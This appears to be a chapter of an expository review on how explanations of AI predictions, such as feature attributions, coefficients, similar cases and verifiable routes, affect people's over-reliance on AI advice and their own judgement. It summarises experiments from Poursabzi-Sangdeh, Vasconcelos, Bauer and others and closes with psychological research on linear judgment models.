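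People who saw only the recommendation followed it in 62% of the cases where it was wrong. People who also saw the predicted outcomes followed it in 71% of those cases. They also followed more of the right recommendations, about 84% compared with 80%. Twice as many loans had right recommendations as wrong ones, but the improvement on them was less than half as large as the decline on the others, so the two changes offset each other. Accuracy was 65.9% without the predicted outcomes and 65.5% with them. People who saw the importance of each attribute behaved much like those who saw only the recommendation, and their accuracy was 66.9%.

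Most of the added reliance came from cases where the model predicted a loss on a loan and recommended declining it. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains. But this was a pilot study, and the increase in over-reliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Larger experiments are needed to establish whether explanations usually make people miss more of an AI's mistakes.

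Participants in all three groups had some ability to recognise bad advice. They rejected 35% of the wrong recommendations and 18% of the right ones. But twice as many recommendations were right as wrong, so the average participant corrected about 1.4 of the AI's mistakes and introduced about 1.5 new ones. This left their accuracy at 66%, almost the same as the AI's.

The result also depended on the cases the researchers chose. The model was right about 85% of the time across their data, but a third of its recommendations were wrong in the chosen set. If the model had been right at its usual rate, and participants had followed right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as in the study, the predicted outcomes would have raised their accuracy from about 74% to 76%. Displaying them would then have looked mildly helpful, even though participants would still have caught a smaller share of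 the model's mistakes than without them.

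## Do people catch more of the AI's mistakes when they see its inputs and reasons?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more often when they can see which attributes it uses and how much each one counts. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people. In three of the four, people who saw this information corrected the model's worst mistakes less than people who did not.

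### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The researchers recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight attributes, such as floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway, and nearly always the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people saw a model that used two attributes, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used all eight. About half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the rest saw only which attributes it used. People who didn't see the coefficients had little more than the prediction to go on, so comparing them with those who did shows what the coefficients added.

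The two-attribute model was a linear formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet came out at $840,000. Both models accounted for 82% of the variation in prices.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Each person practiced on ten apartments, seeing their real prices, and then assessed 12 more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had unusual layouts, and the model priced them far too high.

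People who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none, and their average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's. But understanding the model better did not lead to better price estimates. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-attribute model with its coefficients hidden (p = 0.5). The four groups' average errors in estimating prices differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price. All four groups were more accurate than people without a model and less accurate than the model itself.

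The strangest apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom. People who saw the coefficients could have found this mistake, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not see them (p = 0.003). The average estimate among those who saw two coefficients was $1.48 million.

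The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, and they counted lower estimates as better because the layout was so implausible. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the two-attribute model predicted $1.19 million. People with a model made larger errors on it than people without one, and people who saw coefficients made larger errors than those who did not. But the evidence from this apartment is less consistent, because the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's prediction.

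### Was it too much information?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible coefficients to help, so they ran three more experiments to find out why the coefficients did not. The table shows the results for the three-bathroom apartment, with standardized mean differences (SMDs) calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of showing the coefficients |
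|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Estimates closer to the inflated price (SMD 0.19) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Closer (0.34) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Closer (0.37) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

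The researchers attribute the harm to information overload, saying the coefficients gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. In the third experiment, people studied each apartment before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared.

Another possible reason is that, in the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the model would have guessed an inflated price, which may have pulled their estimate upwards. The fourth experiment left out the guess, and people who saw coefficients still did worse, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

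In the fourth experiment, half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. People who saw the message gave lower estimates, whether or not they could see the coefficients. The same happened with an even stranger apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The message, which described the apartment rather than the model, helped people correct the model more than the coefficients did.

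Information overload explains some of these results better than others. It fits the finding that people who saw eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made slightly larger errors on ordinary apartments. But if the amount of information had kept people from noticing the extra bathrooms, those who saw eight coefficients should have missed them more often than those who saw two. In the first experiment, the number of attributes made no significant difference on the three-bathroom apartment, and people who saw two coefficients ended up closest to the model's price. Perhaps seeing the calculation made the price look justified. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the warning would have helped in either case and the researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned.

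Showing coefficients may have made the model more persuasive. In the third experiment, groups moved between 55% and 64% of the way from their first estimates to the model's, and people moved further when they could see coefficients. However, the planned comparison between the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one showed no significant difference. In the first experiment, people who saw two coefficients reported more confidence in the model's predictions than people who saw the eight-attribute model without coefficients, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not reproduce that result.

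### Attributions compared with similar cases

Coefficients describe a model's general rule, but Chen and colleagues compared two displays about the individual case, LIME attributions and similar past cases. Half of their 26 participants judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

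Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same 16 with an AI. For eight cases, the screen showed the AI's prediction with attributions. For the other eight, it showed the prediction with the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each of those two. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, so it was right on only 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%).

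In Chen and colleagues' study, people who saw similar cases beside the AI's predictions were right 71% of the time on both tasks. This was complementary performance, since people working alone were right about 61% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions. People who saw attributions were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on professions, which was not significantly better than working alone.

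| Correct decisions | Attributions: alone → with AI | Similar cases: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (130 decisions) | 95 → 114 | 88 → 114 |
| AI wrong (78 decisions) | 31 → 16 | 38 → 34 |

When the AI was right, people did equally well whether they saw attributions or similar cases. When it was wrong, people who saw attributions gave about half as many correct answers as they had given alone, while people who saw similar cases gave only a few fewer.

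Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud as they worked, and identified three ways participants came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong opinion about the answer before they considered the prediction. One participant, for example, ignored the AI because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others found a reason in the explanation to doubt the prediction, such as an attribute that seemed to count for too much. Others noticed that the AI was unreliable on cases like the one at hand.

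Attributions seem to have discouraged some people from reading the input. In the biography task, coloured highlights marked the words that influenced the model's prediction, and some people said they scanned the highlights instead of reading the text. People without a firm opinion often deferred to the AI when they found nothing to object to. In ten biography decisions, people who saw attributions gave a wrong answer about someone whose profession they had identified correctly on their own. In four of those decisions, they followed the AI even though they disagreed with its explanation.

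Similar cases made the third route much easier. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar cases on the screen, and people gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. When the AI was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases, so two mistakes were a dependable warning. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, people had no such warning and gave the right answer only 14 times.

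The warning worked because the display included the true answers for similar cases, so two past mistakes were evidence of how well the model does on people like this one. Copying those true answers would have made people right only 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions, so copying does not explain the benefit.

This study was small and exploratory, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Nobody saw the prediction alone, so we can't tell from the figures how much either display added to it. Similar cases have done less well in other experiments. Chen and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin in which attributions did more than similar cases to help people judge when to follow the AI, and Haag's pooled estimate for similar cases was close to zero, with a wide interval.

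### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate just by getting them to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), the explanations in that study, even those written by a human, seemed to make people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

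Vasconcelos and colleagues do not think that this is inevitable. They argue that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, between relying on the AI and making the effort to check it, and that the choice depends on the costs and benefits. They describe the model in words, but a simple formula captures much of its logic. Suppose a right answer is worth b, the AI is right with probability q, and checking always leads to the right answer but takes effort worth c. Following the AI is worth qb on average, and checking is worth b − c, so checking pays when

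c < (1 − q) × b

If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than five times the effort of checking. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. It won't help on an easy task, because people will check the AI anyway, or on a hard task if the explanation is itself hard to follow.

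The researchers tested the model in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions, a highlighted line traced the AI's route from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so people could check the answer by following it.

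In the first study, 340 people solved mazes in three sizes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the highlighted route followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations and chose the right exit more often than people who saw only the recommendation. In the smallest mazes (10 by 10), the route made no difference, as the model predicts for an easy task. The researchers had expected the route to help in the middle size as well, but found no clear effect.

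Another 170 people saw the same route as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right", and had to match each word to a square in the maze. They followed more wrong recommendations than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

The researchers then made the AI's mistakes even more obvious to another group by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong recommendation. The group was tiny, but the result suggests people do not follow an AI when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

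A fourth study paid its 114 participants one cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong recommendations at the higher rate, and the highlighted route helped in this study too.

In the last study, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation, to earn 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation too, to earn fewer. The credits they would give up measure how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

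The researchers expected people's enjoyment of effortful thinking to affect how much they benefited from the explanation, but found no such pattern in the hardest mazes. An exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that the route made less difference to people who enjoy effortful thinking, perhaps because they were checking the AI without it.

The maze studies show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance without anyone forcing people to slow down. The cost-benefit model is harder to test on other researchers' results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' study because it was too easy to judge whether a review was positive, while the explanations for questions from a law school admission test were too complicated. They suggest that the result in the medium mazes was disappointing because these mazes were not hard enough. These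 reasons are all plausible, but unless researchers measure effort in advance, they can explain almost any failure this way.

### Can an attribution verify a prediction?

Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but checking a proposed route is quick, and a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Most decisions can't be checked so easily. Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer.

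A feature attribution does not meet this condition in lending. The officer can check that 60 + 12 − 20 + 3 makes 55, but this verifies the sum, not the applicant's chance of repaying. Nothing on the screen could prove that the applicant will repay, because that depends on what happens after the decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. They also note that their own explanations were perfect, unlike real ones. They had built the AI's errors themselves, and every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A real model can produce sensible-looking attributions for an applicant who later defaults.

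An attribution can still give people a reason to reject a prediction. Suppose a clerk enters the applicant's debts as €1,800 instead of €18,000. The attribution for debts would change from −20 to about +12, and an officer who remembered discussing her large loans might notice that something was wrong. An attribution could also show that a model relies on something irrelevant, as LIME did with the word "Posting" in the classifier of religious posts. However, finding a bad input or a bad reason does not tell the officer the right answer, and a prediction with no obvious flaw may still be wrong.

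The apartment experiments also suggest that people may miss a flaw even when the display gives them enough information to find it. The price of $350,000 per bathroom was on the screen, but people had to connect it with the apartment's odd layout and work out how the two extra bathrooms had affected the total. In terms of the cost-benefit model, this check took effort, and people had no particular reason to make it for that apartment unless the red message prompted them. The experiments didn't show attributions for individual apartments, and a long bar beside "three bathrooms" might have been easier to notice than a coefficient.

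Attributions may also affect people's attitude to the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without feature attributions. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation. This measure is narrower than over-reliance because it leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

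In one study, attributions made the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches, in which people abandon a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But it also went with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more harmful switches. There was no comparable pattern for helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation.

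Experiments often find little overall effect, which may be partly because some people use an attribution to examine the prediction while others take it as a sign that the AI is competent. But the evidence for the individual steps is weaker than the evidence from the maze studies. Matschak and colleagues varied only whether people saw attributions, not how much they trusted the AI or held it responsible. People who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways that made them more likely to follow its mistakes.

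## Do explanations change how people weigh the attributes?

A loan officer who sees attributions all day may start to judge applicants as the model does, even when she has no AI to consult. If the attribution bars for debts are always long, she may give debts more weight. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested for such changes in two experiments, one with laypeople and one with property experts. Attributions changed how much weight people gave particular attributes, and some of the change remained when they no longer had the AI. Predictions without attributions had no detectable lasting effect of this kind.

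### Investing with strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. In each round they had 10 units of money, which they could keep or invest with a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Investing therefore paid off on average when the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study. Investors saw ten attributes of each borrower: five standard personality traits (such as agreeableness), competitiveness, patience, gender, and whether the borrower had younger or older siblings. The researchers picked attributes that people were unlikely to have strong opinions about.

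Everyone made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction, then ten alone again. The last ten decisions concerned the same borrowers as the first ten, in a new order, though the researchers didn't point this out. In the middle stage, 306 people saw only the prediction, while 301 also saw LIME attributions, drawn as green bars for attributes that counted towards repayment and red bars for those that counted against it. Nobody learned how an investment had turned out until the end.

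The researchers inferred people's weights from their choices. They fitted a linear formula that predicted from a borrower's attributes whether people would invest, and took each coefficient as the weight of that attribute. If people invested with 70% of patient borrowers and 50% of impatient ones who were otherwise alike, patience would have a weight of 20 percentage points. The effect of the bars on a weight w is then

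effect = (w later − w at the start, with bars) − (w later − w at the start, prediction only)

The subtraction removes changes that came from practice or from the prediction itself. Bauer and colleagues set aside four of the ten attributes because the two groups may have weighed them differently from the start. The clearest results for the other six attributes follow.

| Attribute | What the bars showed | Effect on its weight while people saw the bars | Effect after the bars were gone |
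|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strongly for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −45% | No significant change |

While the bars were on the screen, people weighted the attributes more like the model did. They also gave the prediction itself about 27% less weight than people who saw no bars, although both groups thought the AI was right about 71% of the time.

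Only some of the changes lasted once the bars were gone. People had distrusted competitive borrowers and favoured patient ones from the start, and they now did so more strongly. They had also given agreeableness by far the most weight, which the bars contradicted, and they went back to doing that. Bauer and colleagues interpret this pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes. The game alone can't establish this, because people may simply remember a long bar more easily than a short one.

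### Why the investors did worse

The bars made people's decisions less accurate, and the loss persisted when they decided alone.

| Correct decisions | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and bars | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The AI was right about 69% of the time, so both groups would have gained by following it more often. Most of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw bars refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The accuracy figures for these decisions imply that nearly all of these borrowers repaid.

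These investors seem to have counted competitiveness twice. The AI had already taken it into account and still predicted repayment, but they saw a long red bar and held it against the borrower. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake by treating the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

About 77% of very competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 80% of the rest, so the red bars reinforced a suspicion that had little basis in this group. A plain statistic on how often competitive people repaid would have shown this.

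Those repayment rates also limit what we can conclude about accuracy from the experiment. Almost four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the AI. Anything that made people more cautious, as long red bars may well do, was bound to lower their scores. The same caution could have raised their scores if most borrowers had defaulted.

### Property experts

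For the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people who had worked in the German property industry for an average of nearly 14 years. The participants estimated the asking price per square metre of real apartments that differed in only three attributes: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether the apartment had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district.

This time the researchers measured beliefs directly, by having the experts use sliders to show how many euros each attribute added to or took off the price. The experts then priced eight other apartments with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a SHAP value in euros for each attribute. Afterwards they set the sliders again for the original apartments.

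Experts who had seen SHAP values moved their sliders by €299 on average. Those who had seen only predictions moved them by €165, practically the same as those who had no help (€166). To find out where the sliders went, the researchers treated each final belief as a mixture:

final belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × SHAP value

If a is 1, the expert has ignored the attribution, and if a is 0, the expert has adopted it completely. The fitted version estimates the two weights separately. In that version, seeing the SHAP values raised the weight on them by about 0.25 and lowered the weight on the earlier belief by about the same amount.

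Experts gave a SHAP value more weight when it agreed with their earlier belief. Bauer and colleagues counted the value as confirming when it had the same sign as the belief, which happened about half the time. Confirming values had a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for contradicting values. A SHAP value of +€600 would therefore add about €280 to the final belief of an expert who already thought the attribute raised prices, but only about €180 to that of an expert who thought it lowered them. For beliefs that experts held with high confidence, the weights were 0.45 and 0.15. For less confident beliefs, the difference was not statistically significant.

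This experiment gives better evidence of confirmation bias than the investment game does, because it compares attributions that agree with the experts' measured beliefs with attributions that disagree. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who updated rationally would give an attribution the same weight in both cases. That is true if the person knows how reliable the AI is, but these experts received no feedback on its accuracy. If an AI contradicts something you have good reason to believe, it is sensible to trust it a little less. Some of the difference in weight may therefore be reasonable caution, and we can't tell from the experiment how much.

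Finally, every expert priced one more apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern German city with a very different housing market, and the AI had never been trained on apartments there. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had been about +€652 for a high share of Green voters and about −€613 for a low share.

| Average estimate in Chemnitz, per square metre | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
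|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen SHAP values gave estimates for the two kinds of district that differed by almost €3,000, more than twice the gap the attributions had shown for Frankfurt and Cologne. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because each expert gave only one estimate and the increase for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. The experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters accounted for most of the effect, as one would expect if they were applying what they had learned. Their estimates were not significantly further from the actual prices than anyone else's.

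### When a bar looks like a rule

An attribute that counts against one person can count in favour of another. In the study's online appendix, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, a sample display uses a long red bar to show that high competitiveness counts against a borrower, while another passage describes a hypothetical man whose high competitiveness makes repayment more likely. Both could be correct descriptions of the same model. The instructions told participants that each explanation concerned "this specific person", but people who repeatedly see the same red bar may still come to regard it as a fact about competitive people in general.

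Suppose a bank's model uses only income and the length of the loan, and the four kinds of applicant below are equally common.

| Predicted chance of repayment | Three-year loan | Five-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40% | 60% |
| High income | 90% | 70% |

A longer loan has smaller instalments, which may help a low earner keep up, while a high earner who needs five years may be in some difficulty. The average prediction is 65%. SHAP, averaging over both orders as before, gives these amounts for two people who want the same five-year loan:

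| Applicant | Average | Income | Five-year loan | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 65 | −10 | +5 | 60% |
| High income | 65 | +10 | −5 | 70% |

LIME's bars for the loan would point in the same directions. A loan officer who concluded from the low earner's green bar that long loans are safer would misjudge the high earner. She would also be wrong about loans in general, since the average prediction is 65% for both lengths.

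After enough cases, she could still learn something true about the model from the bars, such as that long loans go with better predictions for low earners and worse ones for high earners. This would improve her own decisions if borrowers really behaved that way and her new applicants resembled the old ones. A shift in weights can therefore go wrong if the person turns one case into a rule, if the model's rule doesn't match the outcomes, or if the rule doesn't hold in another market.

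For most attributes in the game, the bars followed the borrower's values almost perfectly, so "competitiveness counts against repayment" was a fair summary of the model. But it was a poor guide to these particular borrowers, and a poor reason to overrule a prediction that already took competitiveness into account. This was probably the investors' main problem. The property experts went further and applied a pattern from Frankfurt and Cologne to Chemnitz.

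### How people read the bars

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied people's reasoning by asking 20 students to think aloud while guessing an AI's output from five attributes, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine. Students sometimes saw signed attribution bars, and sometimes bars that showed how important each attribute was but not the direction of its effect. After each guess, they learned what the AI had predicted.

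All the students who saw signed bars roughly added up the bars for and against each answer. They often looked only at the longest bars, and one just counted how many pointed each way. Students who saw unsigned bars used several methods. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important attributes, and some remembered which way each attribute usually pushed and added up the bars accordingly. A few ignored the attributes' values. One student decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever its acidity had a longer bar than its alcohol, although the length of a bar depends on the wine's own values.

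Adding up signed bars is a good way to guess the AI's output, but a loan officer already has the prediction on her screen. What she remembers later matters for her own judgement, so Rawshan and colleagues tested 335 people online, with and without the bars, after ten practice cases. (Another 165 had failed a simple test of whether they understood the display.) When tested without the bars, people who had practised with either kind generally guessed the AI's output better than people who had never seen any. They had learned something about the model, which agrees with Bauer and colleagues' results, but the study did not test whether they could predict the true outcomes.

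CoAX is a computer model of this process. A simulated user stores the practice cases and consults them when a new case arrives. The influence of each remembered case is

influence = e^(−αd) / √t

where d is how much the old case differs from the new one, t is the time since the user saw it, and α is how strongly differences count. A case seen four times as long ago has half the influence, and the oldest drop out of memory. Different versions of the model use these memories in different ways, to match the methods the students described. In the version that adds up bars from memory, the simulated user takes each attribute separately, recalls cases with a similar value, and works out from them which answer that value favours.

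This shortcut works when an attribute always pushes the prediction in the same direction, but it would fail with the five-year loan above, because the user would recall one direction whatever the applicant's income. The students seem to have used a similar shortcut. One said that low acidity pointed to one answer and low pH to the other, without regard to the wine's other attributes.

The researchers matched each person's answers to the version that fitted best. Everyone who could see signed bars matched the adding method, except those whose answers looked random. Without the bars, only 32% to 65% still matched it, depending on the data. The others had gone back to relying on a few attributes that seemed to matter in general, as people do when they have never had an explanation.

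Rawshan and colleagues report that CoAX fits people's answers better than standard machine-learning models. Their figures support this for unsigned bars and for no bars. For signed bars, CoAX predicted individual answers best, but a small neural network did better on the measure that penalises models with more adjustable parts (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The think-aloud study is stronger evidence than the model's fit that people add up signed bars.

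### Learning about oneself

Bauer and colleagues suggested that an overview of the model's general pattern might prevent some of the selective reading they had found. Their group later tested such an overview in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), but to see whether it helps people judge their own ability.

In one study, 149 German estate agents were each asked to estimate the asking prices of four apartments. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the asking price. For each apartment, the agents could make the estimate themselves or hand it over to an AI, whose prediction they could not see. Before they started, about half saw graphs of how each attribute affected the AI's predictions across many apartments, along with three worked examples.

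| | No explanation | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own estimates correct | 54% | 44% |
| Actual share correct | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all apartments | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The graphs made agents less overconfident, and the agents let the AI price more of the apartments that they would have priced badly themselves. They still did worse than the AI alone, whose average error was about €114,000.

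Von Zahn and colleagues found no sign that the agents had learned about prices from the graphs. The graphs didn't change how agents weighed the attributes in their own estimates. For one apartment, agents had to decide whether to hand over the estimate before seeing the attributes, so they couldn't base that decision on how hard the apartment looked to price. If the graphs had taught them how to price apartments, their estimates should have improved there too, but they didn't. This check relies on only 77 estimates, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

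The contrast with the 2023 experiments is hard to attribute to one cause. The estate agents saw an overview once, while the earlier participants saw attributions for case after case. The agents also never saw a prediction while they were deciding. The researchers suggest that both differences may matter.

They repeated the experiment with 152 people who worked in finance and insurance, not counting those excluded for inattention. Each judged whether 30 Lending Club loans had been repaid. Participants who saw the graphs overrated their own accuracy by 4 percentage points rather than 12, handed 59% of the loans to the AI rather than 54%, and reached 66% accuracy overall rather than 63%. Confidence fell mainly among those who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and barely changed among those who found that it matched.

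This is a more encouraging response to disagreement than the property experts' reluctance to give up firm beliefs. But the graphs lowered confidence even where people had no reason to doubt themselves. On loans that people typically got right about 80% of the time, participants without graphs put their chance of being correct at 70%, compared with 66% for those with graphs.

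## Do statistics about each attribute help people combine them?

A bank could show its loan officers statistics about each attribute, such as the share of past borrowers with large debts who defaulted, instead of attributions or graphs of the model. Psychologists have tested similar help since the 1960s. Telling people how each attribute relates to the outcome often improves their judgments, partly by making them more consistent. But attributes overlap, so even an officer who understands every figure can combine the figures wrongly.

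### Good at choosing attributes, bad at combining them

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that people are much better at choosing and recording information than at combining it. He describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors scored biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, on several attributes and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that used the doctors' own attribute scores did predict survival, so the doctors had recorded useful information but lost it when they combined it.

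Dawes found something similar in the admission of psychology students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings teachers gave the same students a few years later (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). A formula that weighted test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and weighting the same three attributes equally reached 0.48. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students, so the size of the gap between the committee and the formulas is uncertain. But if equal weights can work this well, people may not need precise figures on how much each attribute counts.

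People may still need some statistics about each attribute to combine them. Dawes asks how a committee should compare an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. The answer depends on how widely scores and grades vary and how well each predicts success. He thinks most judges don't know how well each predicts success, which they could learn from a statistic about each attribute.

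Inconsistent judgment is a separate problem. Researchers can fit a linear formula to a person's judgments and then use it in that person's place. The formula contains only the person's own weights and is fitted without data on outcomes, yet it usually predicts better than the person does. Goldberg found this for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a personality test. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the same weights to every case, while irrelevant circumstances can sway a person from one case to the next.

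The evidence on loan officers is mixed. In a study by Libby, 43 officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas were then more accurate than the officers whose judgments they were fitted to.

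### Separating weights from consistency

Psychologists use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to tell these two problems apart. They fit two linear formulas to the same cases. One predicts the outcome from the attributes, and the other predicts the person's judgments from the same attributes. The person's accuracy is then

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The averages in the table come from Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, who pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 works. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.)

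| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ra, achievement | Correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes | 0.55 |
| Re, predictability | How well a linear formula can predict the outcome from the attributes | 0.79 |
| Rs, consistency | How well a linear formula can predict the person's judgments | 0.80 |
| G, matching | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high when the person weights the attributes correctly | 0.81 |
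| C | Correlation between what the two formulas miss | 0.05 |

C is above zero when a person makes good use of something the formulas leave out, such as a remark in an interview or an informative combination of attributes. Rs is harder to interpret than its name suggests, because a person who follows a sensible but complicated rule will also be hard to predict with a linear formula.

With the average values, the first part of the equation is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or about 0.51. Perfect weights would raise it to 0.63 and perfect consistency to 0.64, so imperfect weights and inconsistency reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Statistics on each attribute would presumably improve the weights, but there is no obvious reason why they would improve consistency.

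People need the most help with profiles like those in lending, which have many overlapping attributes. Karelaia and Hogarth found that matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three attributes and 0.71 in tasks with more. It was also lower when the attributes overlapped, even after they controlled for the number of attributes. Experts were more consistent than novices in comparable tasks, but their weights were no closer to the correct ones.

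### Telling people how attributes relate to the outcome

Researchers usually have people judge a set of cases, give them information, and have them judge again. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor sorted this information into three kinds. Task information describes how the attributes relate to the outcome, for example how strongly debts are associated with default. Cognitive information describes the person's judgments, such as how heavily a loan officer weights debts. Functional validity information describes how well the judgments match the outcomes. They concluded that task information was responsible for the improvement in people's judgments.

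Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this with 133 students who predicted how many games major league baseball teams had won. The students came back a week later, received one of four combinations of information or none, and repeated the task. Everyone who received task information did significantly better than the group that received nothing. Students who learned only how they themselves had weighted the attributes did no better than the group that received nothing, and adding the other two kinds of information to task information brought no further gain. The groups did not differ in their opinions of the information, even though it had not helped all of them.

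In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) used the same task in a larger experiment with 323 students and again found that people improved only with task information. Whether they saw it as numbers or graphs, or with further elaboration, made little difference.

The average benefit across studies seems modest. Karelaia and Hogarth measured learning as the change in G × Rs, which reflects both a person's weights and how consistently they apply them. G × Rs rose by 0.35 on average when people received task information and by 0.28 when they received no feedback, since practice alone helps. The groups started from different levels, but task information still had a significant effect after the researchers adjusted for this. They do not list task information among the factors that improved ra, the match between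 people's judgments and the actual outcomes. They found no evidence that people learned more when they received cognitive information or heard the right answer after each case.

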